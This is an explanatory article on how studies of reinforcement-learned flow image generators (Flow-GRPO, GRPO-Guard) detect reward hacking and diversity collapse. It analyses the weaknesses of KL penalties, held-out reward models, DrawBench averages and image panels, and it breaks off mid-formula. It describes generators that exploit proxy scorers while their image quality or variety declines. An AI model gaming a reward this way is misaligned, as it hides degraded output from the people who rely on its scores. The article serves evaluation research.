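# How studies of reinforcement-learned flow image generators measure diversity and reward hacking

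## What is trained, what can go wrong and how it is checked

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It learns by imitating a large collection of captioned images, but even a generator that imitates them well makes mistakes. Someone who asks for four giraffes may get five, and the lettering on a sign may be garbled. Since May 2025, researchers have tried to reduce such mistakes in flow-matching generators with a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in this area in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, including some on video, speech or 3D shapes.

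The automatic score is only a proxy for what people want from a picture. A generator trained heavily to raise it may produce images that score well but look bad, or images that look good but are all alike. Studies use various checks for these problems, and many report little damage. The value of that finding depends on whether the check could have detected the damage.

### From noise to image

The usual test models are Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) and FLUX.1-dev. Their original training works with pairs: an image x₀ and a sample x₁ of pure random noise of the same size. A blend of the two,

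xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁,

is the image at t = 0 and the noise at t = 1. Moving along this straight line from image to noise means moving at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict that velocity with as small a squared error as possible. As Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) explain in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, this turns training into an ordinary regression problem, since nobody has to run the generation process to train the network.

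Generating a picture runs the process in reverse. The computer draws fresh noise, then repeatedly gets a velocity from the network and takes a small step back along it. SD3.5-M takes 40 steps by default. Only the initial noise is random, and a number called the seed determines it. The same prompt and seed therefore always give the same picture, and a prompt's pictures vary only when the seed changes.

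### Training by comparison within a group

Reinforcement learning needs more randomness than that, because it works by trying different choices and reinforcing the better ones. Its update formula also requires the probability of each choice. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise at every step and adjusts the step's direction to compensate, so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step is then a random draw from a bell curve whose centre is set by the network, and its probability has a simple formula. Training uses only 10 steps per image, which makes the images rougher, but it ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward.

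The algorithm itself is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its inventors developed for language models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of G images (24 in Flow-GRPO), and each image i receives a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of every step that led to an image with a positive advantage and lowers it for steps that led to an image with a negative advantage. A cap limits the size of each update. Older algorithms train an additional network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

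If a group of four images earns rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 give the same advantages. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) regard this as a danger in image work, because reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation then inflates meaningless differences. The effect should get worse as variety shrinks, because the more alike a group's images are, the smaller the score differences that decide which of them training reinforces.

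### The three training tasks

Liu and colleagues set three tasks that most later papers have kept. The GenEval task uses prompts from templates, such as a photo of four giraffes or of a bench to the left of a bear. An object detector finds the objects and their colours. For counting prompts the reward is

1 − |number found − number asked for| / number asked for,

so five giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For position and colour prompts, the right number of objects earns part of the reward and the right arrangement or colour earns the rest. The training mix leans towards what SD3.5-M does badly. Position prompts are the most common, and prompts for a single object, which the base model already gets right 98% of the time, do not appear at all.

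In the OCR task (optical character recognition, software that reads text in images), every prompt describes a sign with certain words on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 20,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. The reward is 1 − Nₑ/N, with a minimum of zero, where N is the number of characters in the requested text and Nₑ is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text. If the requested word is BAKERY and the sign reads BAKFRY, the reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

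The reward in the PickScore task comes from a trained model rather than a rule. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced the model in *Pick-a-Pic*, for which they built a web application where people typed a prompt, received two images and picked the better one. PickScore starts from CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into embeddings, so that an image and a fitting caption lie close together. The score is the inner product of the prompt and image embeddings, times a constant. Kirstain and colleagues trained the network on about 584,000 choices so that the preferred images tended to score higher. On new prompts, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for people who had not written the prompt and 56.8% for random guessing (ties push that figure above one half). They also noticed that PickScore often favoured the more attractive image, sometimes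 even when that image followed the prompt less closely.

Each of these rewards either ignores most of the picture or grades it unreliably. An object detector checks whether giraffes are recognizable, not whether the photograph is good, and text recognition checks only the letters. He and colleagues point out that learned scores are accurate only for images like those in their training data, and that reinforcement learning can lead a generator to produce very different images.

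### A definition of reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward. A policy is the rule that produces the behaviour, in this case the image generator. The paper shows that, across all possible randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant. Almost every useful proxy fails this test, so the test does little to distinguish bad cases from harmless ones.

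The version now current in image work comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. It has two parts. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the things the base policy normally produces, since otherwise it was never a proxy at all. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If J(π, R) is the average reward R that policy π earns, R̃ the proxy and R the true reward, the proxy is hackable when

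J(π, R) < J(π_base, R) for some π that maximizes J(π, R̃).

Their example is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars that maximize average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while people on the ramps never get to work. He et al. adopt the definition for image generators, using the model before reinforcement learning as the baseline.

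A run counts as reward hacking only if its quality ends below the base model's, so a run that loses half of an early gain in quality does not count. The definition of a hackable proxy concerns the optimum, which no real run reaches. A short run can therefore stay above the base model in quality even when trained on a proxy that a longer run would exploit.

J also doesn't measure variety if the true reward grades each image separately, because J is an average over images. A generator that produces the same excellent image for every seed would then get a top score. Lost variety counts as reward hacking only if the true reward includes variety. Researchers in this field usually include it informally. Liu and colleagues, for example, use the term "reward hacking" when the reward rises while image quality or diversity declines.

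### Why a weak penalty narrows the output

The standard defence is a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training subtracts β times this quantity from the reward. In a flow model, the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the trained and base velocities.

With the penalty in place, one can calculate where training would end if it ran to perfection. The task is to find the distribution p over images that maximizes the average proxy reward minus β·KL(p ‖ p_base). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the short derivation. Set the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

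R̃(x) − β·(log(p(x)/p_base(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for p(x) gives

p*(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp(R̃(x)/β).

The optimum is the base model's own distribution, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. For two images that the base model makes equally often, the ratio of their new probabilities is exp(difference in reward / β). Let the difference be 0.1. At β = 1 the better-scoring image becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other, at β = 0.1 it becomes 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 0.01 about 22,000 times. If the proxy has the two images the wrong way round, the same arithmetic applies to the worse one. (These values of β are illustrative. Liu and colleagues used 0.04 for GenEval and OCR and 0.01 for PickScore, but there β multiplies a penalty at each step and competes with normalized advantages, so those numbers do not go straight into the formula.)

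As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability collects on the images with the highest reward. A learned score like PickScore hardly ever gives two images exactly the same value, so in the limit each prompt yields one image. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect a loss of diversity under rule-based rewards too, even though thousands of different signs can all earn a perfect 1 and the formula keeps the base model's proportions among ties. With a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal result is the base model with its failures removed, but a real network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly. Among the distributions it can represent, those with the highest pass rate tend to repeat a few safe outputs, and a small β favours these, though the argument gives no estimate of how much diversity is lost.

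*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards few outputs to the maximization of average reward itself. In this account, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning to hold it in check. He et al. show both ways of mistuning the penalty in a toy problem, where a small network had to find several separate clusters of high-reward points. With a large β the reward failed to rise, and with a small one the output collapsed. Laidlaw et al. also criticize the KL measure because it grows only slowly for outputs that the base policy would almost never produce, which is where proxies tend to break down. They recommend the χ² divergence, which penalizes such outputs far more heavily.

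### Four kinds of damage

Loss of image quality is the most visible kind of reward hacking. He et al. show an example from the OCR task, where the prompt asks for a storefront with a word on it. The generated image contains the word and receives a high reward, but the rest of the picture is noisy, with a blurred background and artifacts.

A picture can have no technical faults and still not match its prompt. For example, a prompt for an exhausted, muddy boxer after a lost fight might produce a clean, handsome athlete under studio lights. A preference score biased toward attractive images could well rate this picture above a more faithful one.

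The other two are forms of homogenization, which can be detected only by comparing images. In per-prompt homogenization, changing the seed barely changes the image. Ten seeds for the prompt "a woman on a horse" all produce the same woman on the same horse from the same angle. In cross-prompt homogenization, different prompts produce images with the same features. For example, a fisherman, a judge and a schoolteacher all have the same smooth young face in the same golden light.

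Measuring variety among images for the same prompt gives only weak evidence about variety across prompts, and vice versa. A generator might vary pose and background from seed to seed but give everyone the same face, so the images for each prompt look diverse but the whole collection does not. Or it might produce the same image every time it is given a particular prompt, but use a different style for each prompt.

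### The checks

A held-out reward model is a scoring model that was not used in training. If the proxy reward rises while the held-out score falls, training has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the generator may have improved, or the two scores may share a weakness.

Researchers also compute quality scores on unfamiliar prompts, because a generator trained on prompts for signs may have got worse at everything else. They usually use DrawBench, which has 200 prompts in 11 categories. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) judged DrawBench too small for stable evaluation, which matters when researchers claim that a score has barely changed.

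Studies commonly measure diversity by embedding distance. A vision model converts several images generated from the same prompt into embeddings, and the average distance between pairs is the diversity score. This score omits any differences the vision model does not encode.

In visual inspection, researchers look at samples and print some of them in the paper. This can reveal damage that nobody thought to score, but readers see only a few selected images. Human votes, in which people compare two images side by side and pick the better one, come closest to the goal. But voters too can miss a lack of diversity, because someone who sees one image from each generator can't tell whether another seed would have produced the same image.

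### What the scoring models measure

Two of the common scores ignore the prompt. Aesthetic Score is a linear model on top of CLIP's image embedding, trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated pictures. DeQA uses a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, to estimate how much distortion, damaged texture and similar low-level faults reduce perceived quality. A sharp picture can score well on both even if it doesn't show what the prompt asked for. CLIPScore instead measures how well the image matches the prompt, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two. CLIP learned this matching from captions rather than from people's preferences.

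Like PickScore, the remaining scores come from human judgements of generated images. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators rated images for agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked them. Wu and colleagues built HPSv2 on a larger collection and used ChatGPT to remove style words from user prompts, after finding that about 15% of the prompts in their source named one particular artist. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argued in *HPSv3* that the older data sets covered only outdated generators and lacked high-quality photographs to mark the upper end of the scale, so they added such photographs and images from newer generators. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that grades images and videos, on about 236,000 samples.

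| Score | Built on | Human judgements used | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 choices by web users | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-and-text network | 137,000 comparisons by annotators | DiffusionDB, an archive of user prompts and their images |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 645,000 comparisons by contractors | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, photographs |
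| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons by annotators and Midjourney users | 16 generators, among them FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and photographs |
| UnifiedReward | a vision-language model | about 69,000 samples on image generation | EvalMuse, Human Preference Dataset, Open-Image-Preferences |

None of these models reliably predicts which of two images people will prefer. On the test prompts of Xu and colleagues, CLIPScore matched human preferences 54.8% of the time, Aesthetic Score 57.4% and ImageReward 65.1%, where chance is 50%. Annotators in that study agreed with one another on only 65.3% of pairs. Averages over many images are more reliable. When Kirstain and colleagues compared nine generators, PickScore's results had a correlation of 0.917 with human judgments, but none of those generators had been trained to score well on PickScore.

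The scores are also not fully independent, so three held-out scores that rise together may provide little more evidence than one. PickScore, HPSv2, Aesthetic Score and CLIPScore are all built on CLIP. HPSv3 extends the HPSv2 dataset, and UnifiedReward also uses data from the Human Preference Dataset. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 were trained on images from generators older than SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev, so the images they score from these two models differ from their training data even before reinforcement learning begins.

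All of these rewards score one image at a time. Wang and colleagues designed UnifiedReward to compare two images as well, but the comparison determines which is better, not how similar they are. An average of per-image scores does not depend on how the images relate to each other. Twenty-four copies of a picture that scores 0.9 have the same average as twenty-four different pictures that each score 0.9. Metrics such as FID, recall and the Vendi score instead take a whole set of images as input.

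## Flow-GRPO: the first claim of very little reward hacking

Flow-GRPO (Liu et al., May 2025) reports in its abstract that "very little reward hacking occurred", meaning that rewards rose without an appreciable loss of image quality or diversity. The paper supports the claim about quality with a table of automatic scores and the claim about diversity with a set of printed images.

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M separately on each of the three tasks, once with the KL penalty (β = 0.04, or 0.01 for PickScore) and once without it. They measured each trained model's task score on test prompts from the same task. They then had each model make images for the DrawBench prompts and averaged five scores over those images: Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward.

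| Model | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M before training | GenEval 0.63; OCR 0.59; PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval task, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval task, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| OCR task, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
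| OCR task, with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore task, no KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore task, with KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

(The second column uses each task's own test prompts, and the other five use DrawBench. PickScore therefore appears twice, on different prompts.)

### Quality on the rule-based tasks

On GenEval, the runs with and without the penalty both end with a task score of 0.95, but they produce very different images. DeQA grades images from 1 to 5, where 4 is good and 3 is fair. Without the penalty, the average DeQA score on DrawBench drops from 4.07 to 2.77, so the typical image goes from good to slightly worse than fair. ImageReward falls by half. The task score doesn't reflect these drops because it depends only on what the object detector finds.

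With the penalty, DeQA stays at 4.01 and ImageReward ends above the base model. The OCR runs follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Without the penalty, text accuracy is 0.93 and DeQA falls to 3.66; with it, accuracy is 0.92 and DeQA stays at 4.06. Training with the penalty takes longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stopping early would, because halting the unpenalized run before the images got worse would have given up part of the gain in counting and positioning. The penalized run got the whole gain and kept the quality.

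The unpenalized runs also show that the scores can detect damage, since the printed images are visibly and seriously damaged and all five DrawBench scores fell. The same scores hardly move in the penalized runs, which is evidence that damage of this kind and size did not occur there. Many later reports of "no reward hacking" lack such a comparison, so it's hard to know whether a flat score means that the images are undamaged or that the score doesn't detect the damage.

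The penalty protects DeQA better than Aesthetic Score. On GenEval, Aesthetic Score falls by 0.46 without the penalty and by 0.14 with it, so about 30% of the loss remains. DeQA falls by 1.30 without the penalty and by 0.06 with it, so about 5% remains. The OCR runs give similar proportions, 27% for Aesthetic Score and 2% for DeQA. The penalized models seem to make images that are technically about as clean as before but a little less attractive.

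Whether that counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on which score stands in for the true reward. It does, by a small margin, if that score is Aesthetic Score, which is 5.39 for the base model and 5.25 for the penalized GenEval model, but not if it is ImageReward or UnifiedReward. Liu and colleagues do not name any of the five scores as the true reward, and by writing "appreciable" they set small losses aside. That is fair for a drop this small, though an average score doesn't show whether a viewer would notice the difference.

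### Higher scores and repeated images

On the PickScore task, by contrast, all five DrawBench scores rise without the penalty. Aesthetic Score goes from 5.39 to 6.15, ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.24, and even DeQA rises slightly, from 4.07 to 4.16. From the table alone, one would conclude that this model is better than the base model in every respect and that the penalty is unnecessary.

However, when Liu and colleagues looked at the images, they saw that different seeds gave nearly identical pictures, so the random noise had largely stopped affecting the output. The formula for the ideal policy predicts roughly this outcome as β goes to zero.

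In the table, this collapsed model scores almost the same as the one trained with the penalty, which kept its diversity according to the same researchers. On DrawBench the two differ by 0.03 in PickScore, 0.04 in ImageReward, 0.06 in DeQA and 0.09 in UnifiedReward. The largest gap is in Aesthetic Score, where the collapsed model is ahead, 6.15 to 5.92. These scores give little reason to suspect that either model collapsed.

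Liu and colleagues attribute the rising scores to overlap between PickScore and the five metrics used for checking. This explanation has some merit. PickScore is one of the five, Aesthetic Score is also built on CLIP, and ImageReward was trained on similar human judgements. A generator that scores well on PickScore should therefore score well on the other two.

But overlap explains only why the quality scores rose, not why they didn't reflect the loss of diversity. DeQA scores rose too, although DeQA ignores the prompt and has little in common with PickScore. A metric that scores images one at a time would miss the repetition even if it scored each image perfectly and was trained on entirely separate data. Xu and colleagues' annotators for ImageReward saw several images for the same prompt, but they did not grade how much the images differed.

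Researchers could address the overlap by adding a less related reward model to the checks. That would help against a bias that PickScore shares with ImageReward, but not against repeated images.

The claim about diversity therefore rests on the image panels, which show varied pictures from the penalized model next to repetitive ones from the unpenalized model. Flow-GRPO reports no diversity number for any of its models, as the paper introducing the DivGenBench benchmark later pointed out. The first numbers for penalized models in this reference come from a later study, DRIFT. Measuring diversity would have taken little extra work, since an embedding distance needs only a few images per prompt and the generator already makes 24 during training.

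Even less is known about GenEval and OCR. The panels for those tasks address quality and don't show whether the unpenalized models also produced repetitive images. Theory doesn't settle the question, since a model could lose sharpness with or without losing variety.

In their survey, Liu, He and Li discuss loss of variety and reward hacking under separate headings. They attribute the loss of variety to reward models that give higher scores to certain styles, compositions and colour schemes, so that repeated training makes the outputs more alike. They describe reward hacking as rising scores accompanied by artifacts, oversaturated colours and monotonous style. Monotonous style is also a loss of variety, so the two problems overlap. Separating them still helps in reading Flow-GRPO, because its one sentence about reward hacking covers two findings, one supported by a good measurement and the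 other by none.

### What DrawBench was made for

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which presented the Imagen generator, introduced DrawBench as a set of prompts for comparisons by human raters, not for automatic scoring. For each prompt, a rater saw eight randomly chosen images from each of two models, then judged which set was of higher quality and which better represented the caption. Each of the 11 categories had 25 raters, for a total of 275.

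Neither question is about variety, but a rater who saw eight images of the same horse in the same pose could have noticed the repetition and might have marked the set down for it. Liu and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the raters with scoring models, each of which takes one image at a time. This makes the test easy enough to repeat after every training run, but it removes the only part of the original procedure that could have exposed a collapse in variety.

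The DrawBench prompts test some of the same skills as the training tasks. *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022) lists colours, counting, positions and text among DrawBench's categories. The GenEval task trains the first three, and the OCR task trains the fourth. ImageReward and UnifiedReward both give higher scores to images that match the prompt. So when ImageReward rises from 0.87 to 1.03 after GenEval training, part of the rise may come from DrawBench prompts that ask for a certain number of objects, because the model has been trained to get this right.

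That improvement is real, and users would welcome it. But it makes side effects harder to detect, because gains on counting prompts can offset losses on prompts from Reddit or prompts with rare words. Averaging each category separately, or averaging only the categories unrelated to the training task, would distinguish these gains from any losses.

Flow-GRPO's table also omits quality scores for the task prompts, which training affects most directly. It reports the five quality scores for DrawBench prompts and only the task score for task prompts. The noisy storefront that He and colleagues show comes from a task prompt. If a generator learned to sacrifice the background only when a prompt asks for a sign, OCR accuracy would rise, and the DrawBench averages would change only through the few prompts that ask for text. The unpenalized runs show that severe damage spreads well beyond the training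 prompts, but milder damage may not spread as far.

DrawBench is also small, with only 200 prompts. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) introduced PartiPrompts, a set of 1,600. It labels each prompt separately for its subject and its type of difficulty, such as quantity or fine detail, while DrawBench mixes the two in a single list of labels. Having more prompts makes small changes in a score easier to detect. Suppose the change varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average is then 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, for DrawBench and about 0.013 for PartiPrompts. A real decline of 0.05 would be about four standard errors with PartiPrompts but less than one and a half with DrawBench, where it could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

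### How an average hides rare failures

Liu and colleagues say in their NeurIPS slides that the KL penalty "can effectively prevent reward hacking". But the paper lists among its limitations that hacking still happens occasionally, on certain prompts, even with the penalty.

This admission is fully compatible with the table. Suppose that training ruins the images for 5% of the prompts, which for DrawBench means ten of them, and leaves the others untouched. Each ruined prompt loses 1.0 on DeQA, a drop from good to fair. The average then falls by

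0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05,

from 4.07 to 4.02. The penalized GenEval model actually scored 4.01. That result could come from a barely perceptible softening of every image, or from 12 prompts out of 200 that each lost a full point while the rest stayed as they were. A user would hardly care about the first. The second would be a fault worth finding, and the average is the same in both cases.

ImageReward rose by an average of 0.16 in the same run, but this doesn't show that few prompts got worse, because gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. If 10% of the prompts had lost 1.0, an average gain of only 0.29 on the remaining 90% would have produced the same rise, since 0.9 × 0.29 − 0.1 × 1.0 ≈ 0.16.

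The scoring models score each image separately, so researchers could tell these cases apart by looking at the scores before averaging them. They could report how many prompts lost more than half a point, or the mean change for the worst tenth of prompts. They would need a baseline, because a prompt's score also changes when only the seed changes. To get one, they could generate and score the base model's images twice with different seeds, then count how many prompts drop by more than half a point between the two rounds. If the trained model shows three such drops and the base model shows four, seed variation is enough to explain them. If the trained model shows fifteen, researchers should examine those prompts.

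Such counts would still depend on the scoring model's scores for individual images, which are often wrong. The list of worst prompts is best used to choose which images a person should inspect.

### How much a panel of images can reveal

The most important finding in Flow-GRPO came from visual inspection. All five scores improved in the unpenalized PickScore run, and people discovered the collapse by looking at the pictures. They didn't have to define diversity beforehand or choose an embedding, because when every seed gives the same picture, comparing two seeds is enough to see it.

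Inspection is much weaker as evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose that 2% of prompts trigger hacking and that a paper prints images for 12 randomly chosen prompts. Each prompt is clean with probability 0.98, so the chance that all 12 are clean is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78.

If 2% of prompts were hacked, a panel of 12 would include none of them almost four times out of five. The paper would have to show 149 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If 10% were hacked, 12 prompts would miss the problem only 28% of the time. A small panel can therefore provide evidence against widespread damage, but it provides almost none about the occasional failures that Liu and colleagues mention.

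The calculation also assumes a random choice, but researchers usually pick the prompts shown in a paper to illustrate a point. In Flow-GRPO the point is the contrast between training with and without the penalty, so the panels naturally feature prompts where that contrast is plain. This isn't dishonest, but readers can't judge from such panels how common either outcome is. The original DrawBench procedure avoided the problem, at least for the images, by showing raters random samples.

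Partial losses of diversity are hard to see by looking at a few samples. Suppose the base model chooses among 20 equally likely compositions for a prompt, and training cuts these to 10 equally likely ones. The probability that a row of four seeds shows four different compositions is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.73, for the base model and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, for the trained model. A single row can't reliably distinguish the two, because the trained model's row has no repeats about half the time and the base model's row has one or more about a quarter of the time. Over 100 such prompts the difference would be clear, with about 73 rows without repeats for the base model and about 50 for the trained model, but finding it requires someone to count the repeats.

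Real images are harder to judge than this, because they don't fall into distinct compositions. Two pictures of a woman on a horse may differ only in the colour of the horse, and one viewer will call them varied and another repetitive. The panels for the penalized PickScore model show convincingly that it did not collapse the way the unpenalized one did, but they don't rule out a considerable loss of diversity compared with SD3.5-M.

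A row of seeds for one prompt also doesn't show homogenization across prompts. To notice that a fisherman and a judge have the same face, a viewer needs to see images from many prompts side by side, preferably with the base model's versions. PickScore training is the first place to look, because Aesthetic Score rises there by 0.53 even with the penalty, so the images have moved towards what the scoring model rates as attractive. The average of 5.92 doesn't show whether they became attractive in many different ways or all in the same way.

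### New objects and higher counts

Flow-GRPO also tests generalization on the GenEval task. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 of the benchmark's 80 object classes and tested it on the other 20. The overall score on the unseen classes rose from 0.64 for the base model to 0.90. In a second test, they trained on prompts for two, three or four objects and tested on prompts for more. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48 for five or six objects, and from 0.02 to 0.12 for twelve.

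These results show that the model learned something about counting and arranging that carries over to objects it had not trained on, although it quickly does worse as the numbers grow. They rule out one explanation of the 0.95 score, that the model had memorized responses for particular objects and numbers.

The scores on unseen classes and object counts are weak evidence about reward hacking, because they come from the same kind of grader as the one used in training. For example, a generator might learn to paint objects well apart against an empty background, since overlapping objects confuse a detector. It would do the same with the 20 new classes and with six objects instead of four, so its scores would rise even if it had learned only this trick. The unpenalized GenEval run still scored 0.95 on test prompts, although its images were bad enough to bring DeQA down to 2.77.

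The third test, T2I-CompBench++, comes closer to an independent check because it has its own prompts and graders. Its prompts combine several objects and attributes. It uses a different object detector to grade positions and counts, and a question-answering model to grade colours, shapes and textures. The penalized GenEval model improved on most of the benchmark. Its score rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for positions in the picture plane and from 0.59 to 0.68 for counts, but fell from 0.73 to 0.72 for texture.

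The T2I-CompBench++ result makes it unlikely that the model learned a trick specific to GenEval's detector, since such a trick should have failed there. It does not rule out tricks that work on detectors in general, such as the empty background. Like GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ checks whether the requested things are in the picture. It does not grade the lighting, the sharpness or the rest of the scene, or compare images from different seeds.

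## GRPO-Guard: held-out scores that rise while faces become identical

All five of Liu and colleagues' quality scores rose for their unpenalized PickScore model, so they found its collapse by looking at its pictures. In *GRPO-Guard* (October 2025; CVPR 2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on the same three tasks, also without a KL penalty, and combined three held-out reward models into one gold score. Their remedy for reward hacking, also called GRPO-Guard, recentres and rescales the probability ratios that GRPO uses to cap updates. In flow models these ratios tend to fall below 1, and the cap then fails to restrain updates that make high-scoring images more likely.

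To get the gold score, Wang and colleagues average HPSv2 (H), ImageReward (I) and UnifiedReward (U) over a set of images, divide each average by the base model's, and take the mean of the three ratios:

gold score = (H/H₀ + I/I₀ + U/U₀) / 3.

The base model scores 1 by construction, and a model below 1 has got worse on average.

| Model | Steps | Task score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Gold score |
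|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M before training | – | GenEval 0.63; OCR 0.58; PickScore 21.5 | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval task | 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Flow-GRPO, OCR task | 480 | 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore task | 1,020 | 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |
| GRPO-Guard, GenEval task | 1,860 | 0.95 | 0.254 | 0.87 | 3.22 | 0.89 |
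| GRPO-Guard, OCR task | 480 | 0.93 | 0.286 | 1.06 | 3.29 | 0.99 |
| GRPO-Guard, PickScore task | 1,020 | 23.3 | 0.337 | 1.47 | 3.54 | 1.20 |

### The rule-based tasks

Flow-GRPO's gold score drops to 0.84 after GenEval training and 0.88 after OCR training, and all three components fall both times. The images also get worse. As OCR training goes on, the lettering takes up more of the image until the scene around it disappears. The OCR model also gets worse at counting and arranging objects, and its GenEval score is 0.52, compared with 0.63 for the base model.

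Wang and colleagues also tested DanceGRPO, a similar training method, on FLUX.1-dev. The gold score fell to 0.88 on GenEval and 0.96 on OCR, and the images in the paper have obvious horizontal and vertical stripes.

The gold score is harder to interpret than these declines suggest. Wang and colleagues describe the images from Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO as unusable in practice and those from GRPO-Guard as comparable to the base model's. Yet GRPO-Guard's GenEval model scores 0.89, about the same as Flow-GRPO's OCR model (0.88) and well below DanceGRPO's OCR model (0.96). If their judgement of the images is right, a gold score of about 0.9 can go with either good or ruined pictures. If the gold score is right, GRPO-Guard's GenEval model is a case of reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, since its gold score ends below the base model's.

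### The PickScore task

Wang and colleagues found that after PickScore training, Flow-GRPO's model draws nearly the same face for every seed and gives people distorted bodies. Its gold score is still 1.16, the second-highest in the table, and a reader with only the table would call the run a success. GRPO-Guard's model, whose faces stay varied in the printed comparison, scores 1.20. That lead of 0.04 is smaller than GRPO-Guard's lead on either of the other tasks, so a reader couldn't tell from the gold scores that the PickScore run was the one that lost its variety.

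The rule-based scores don't reflect the repeated faces either. The model that produces them scores higher than SD3.5-M on GenEval (0.67 against 0.63) and on text rendering (0.64 against 0.58), although it was trained on neither. Both scores rose even though they come from an object detector and a text reader, which have little in common with a model of human preferences.

An average of single-image scores can't detect faces that repeat across images, but a distorted body is visible in a single image, and a reward model could give that image a lower score. Either the three reward models barely penalize bad proportions, or they do and the gains in other respects were larger. Scoring the distorted images separately and comparing them with the base model's images for the same prompts could show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only overall averages.

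The only evidence for the repeated faces is a panel of images. The paper doesn't count how many prompts are affected or report a diversity metric. A count would have to allow for prompts that name a famous actress, since those should produce the same face every time. The paper is also a little inconsistent about how serious the problem is. Its results section calls it "clear reward hacking", which fits the images, but its description of the training settings refers to "relatively minor reward hacking" on PickScore, which fits the scores.

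### What the 1.16 consists of

The three ratios for the PickScore run are

0.329/0.293 ≈ 1.12, 1.40/1.06 ≈ 1.32 and 3.46/3.31 ≈ 1.05,

and their mean is 1.16. ImageReward supplies 0.32 of the combined gain of 0.49, about two-thirds, although the formula appears to weight the three models equally.

This dominance is an accident of where ImageReward's zero happens to lie. As *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) explains, ImageReward is a Bradley-Terry model, which learns from comparisons. If two images for the same prompt have scores a and b, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

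1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

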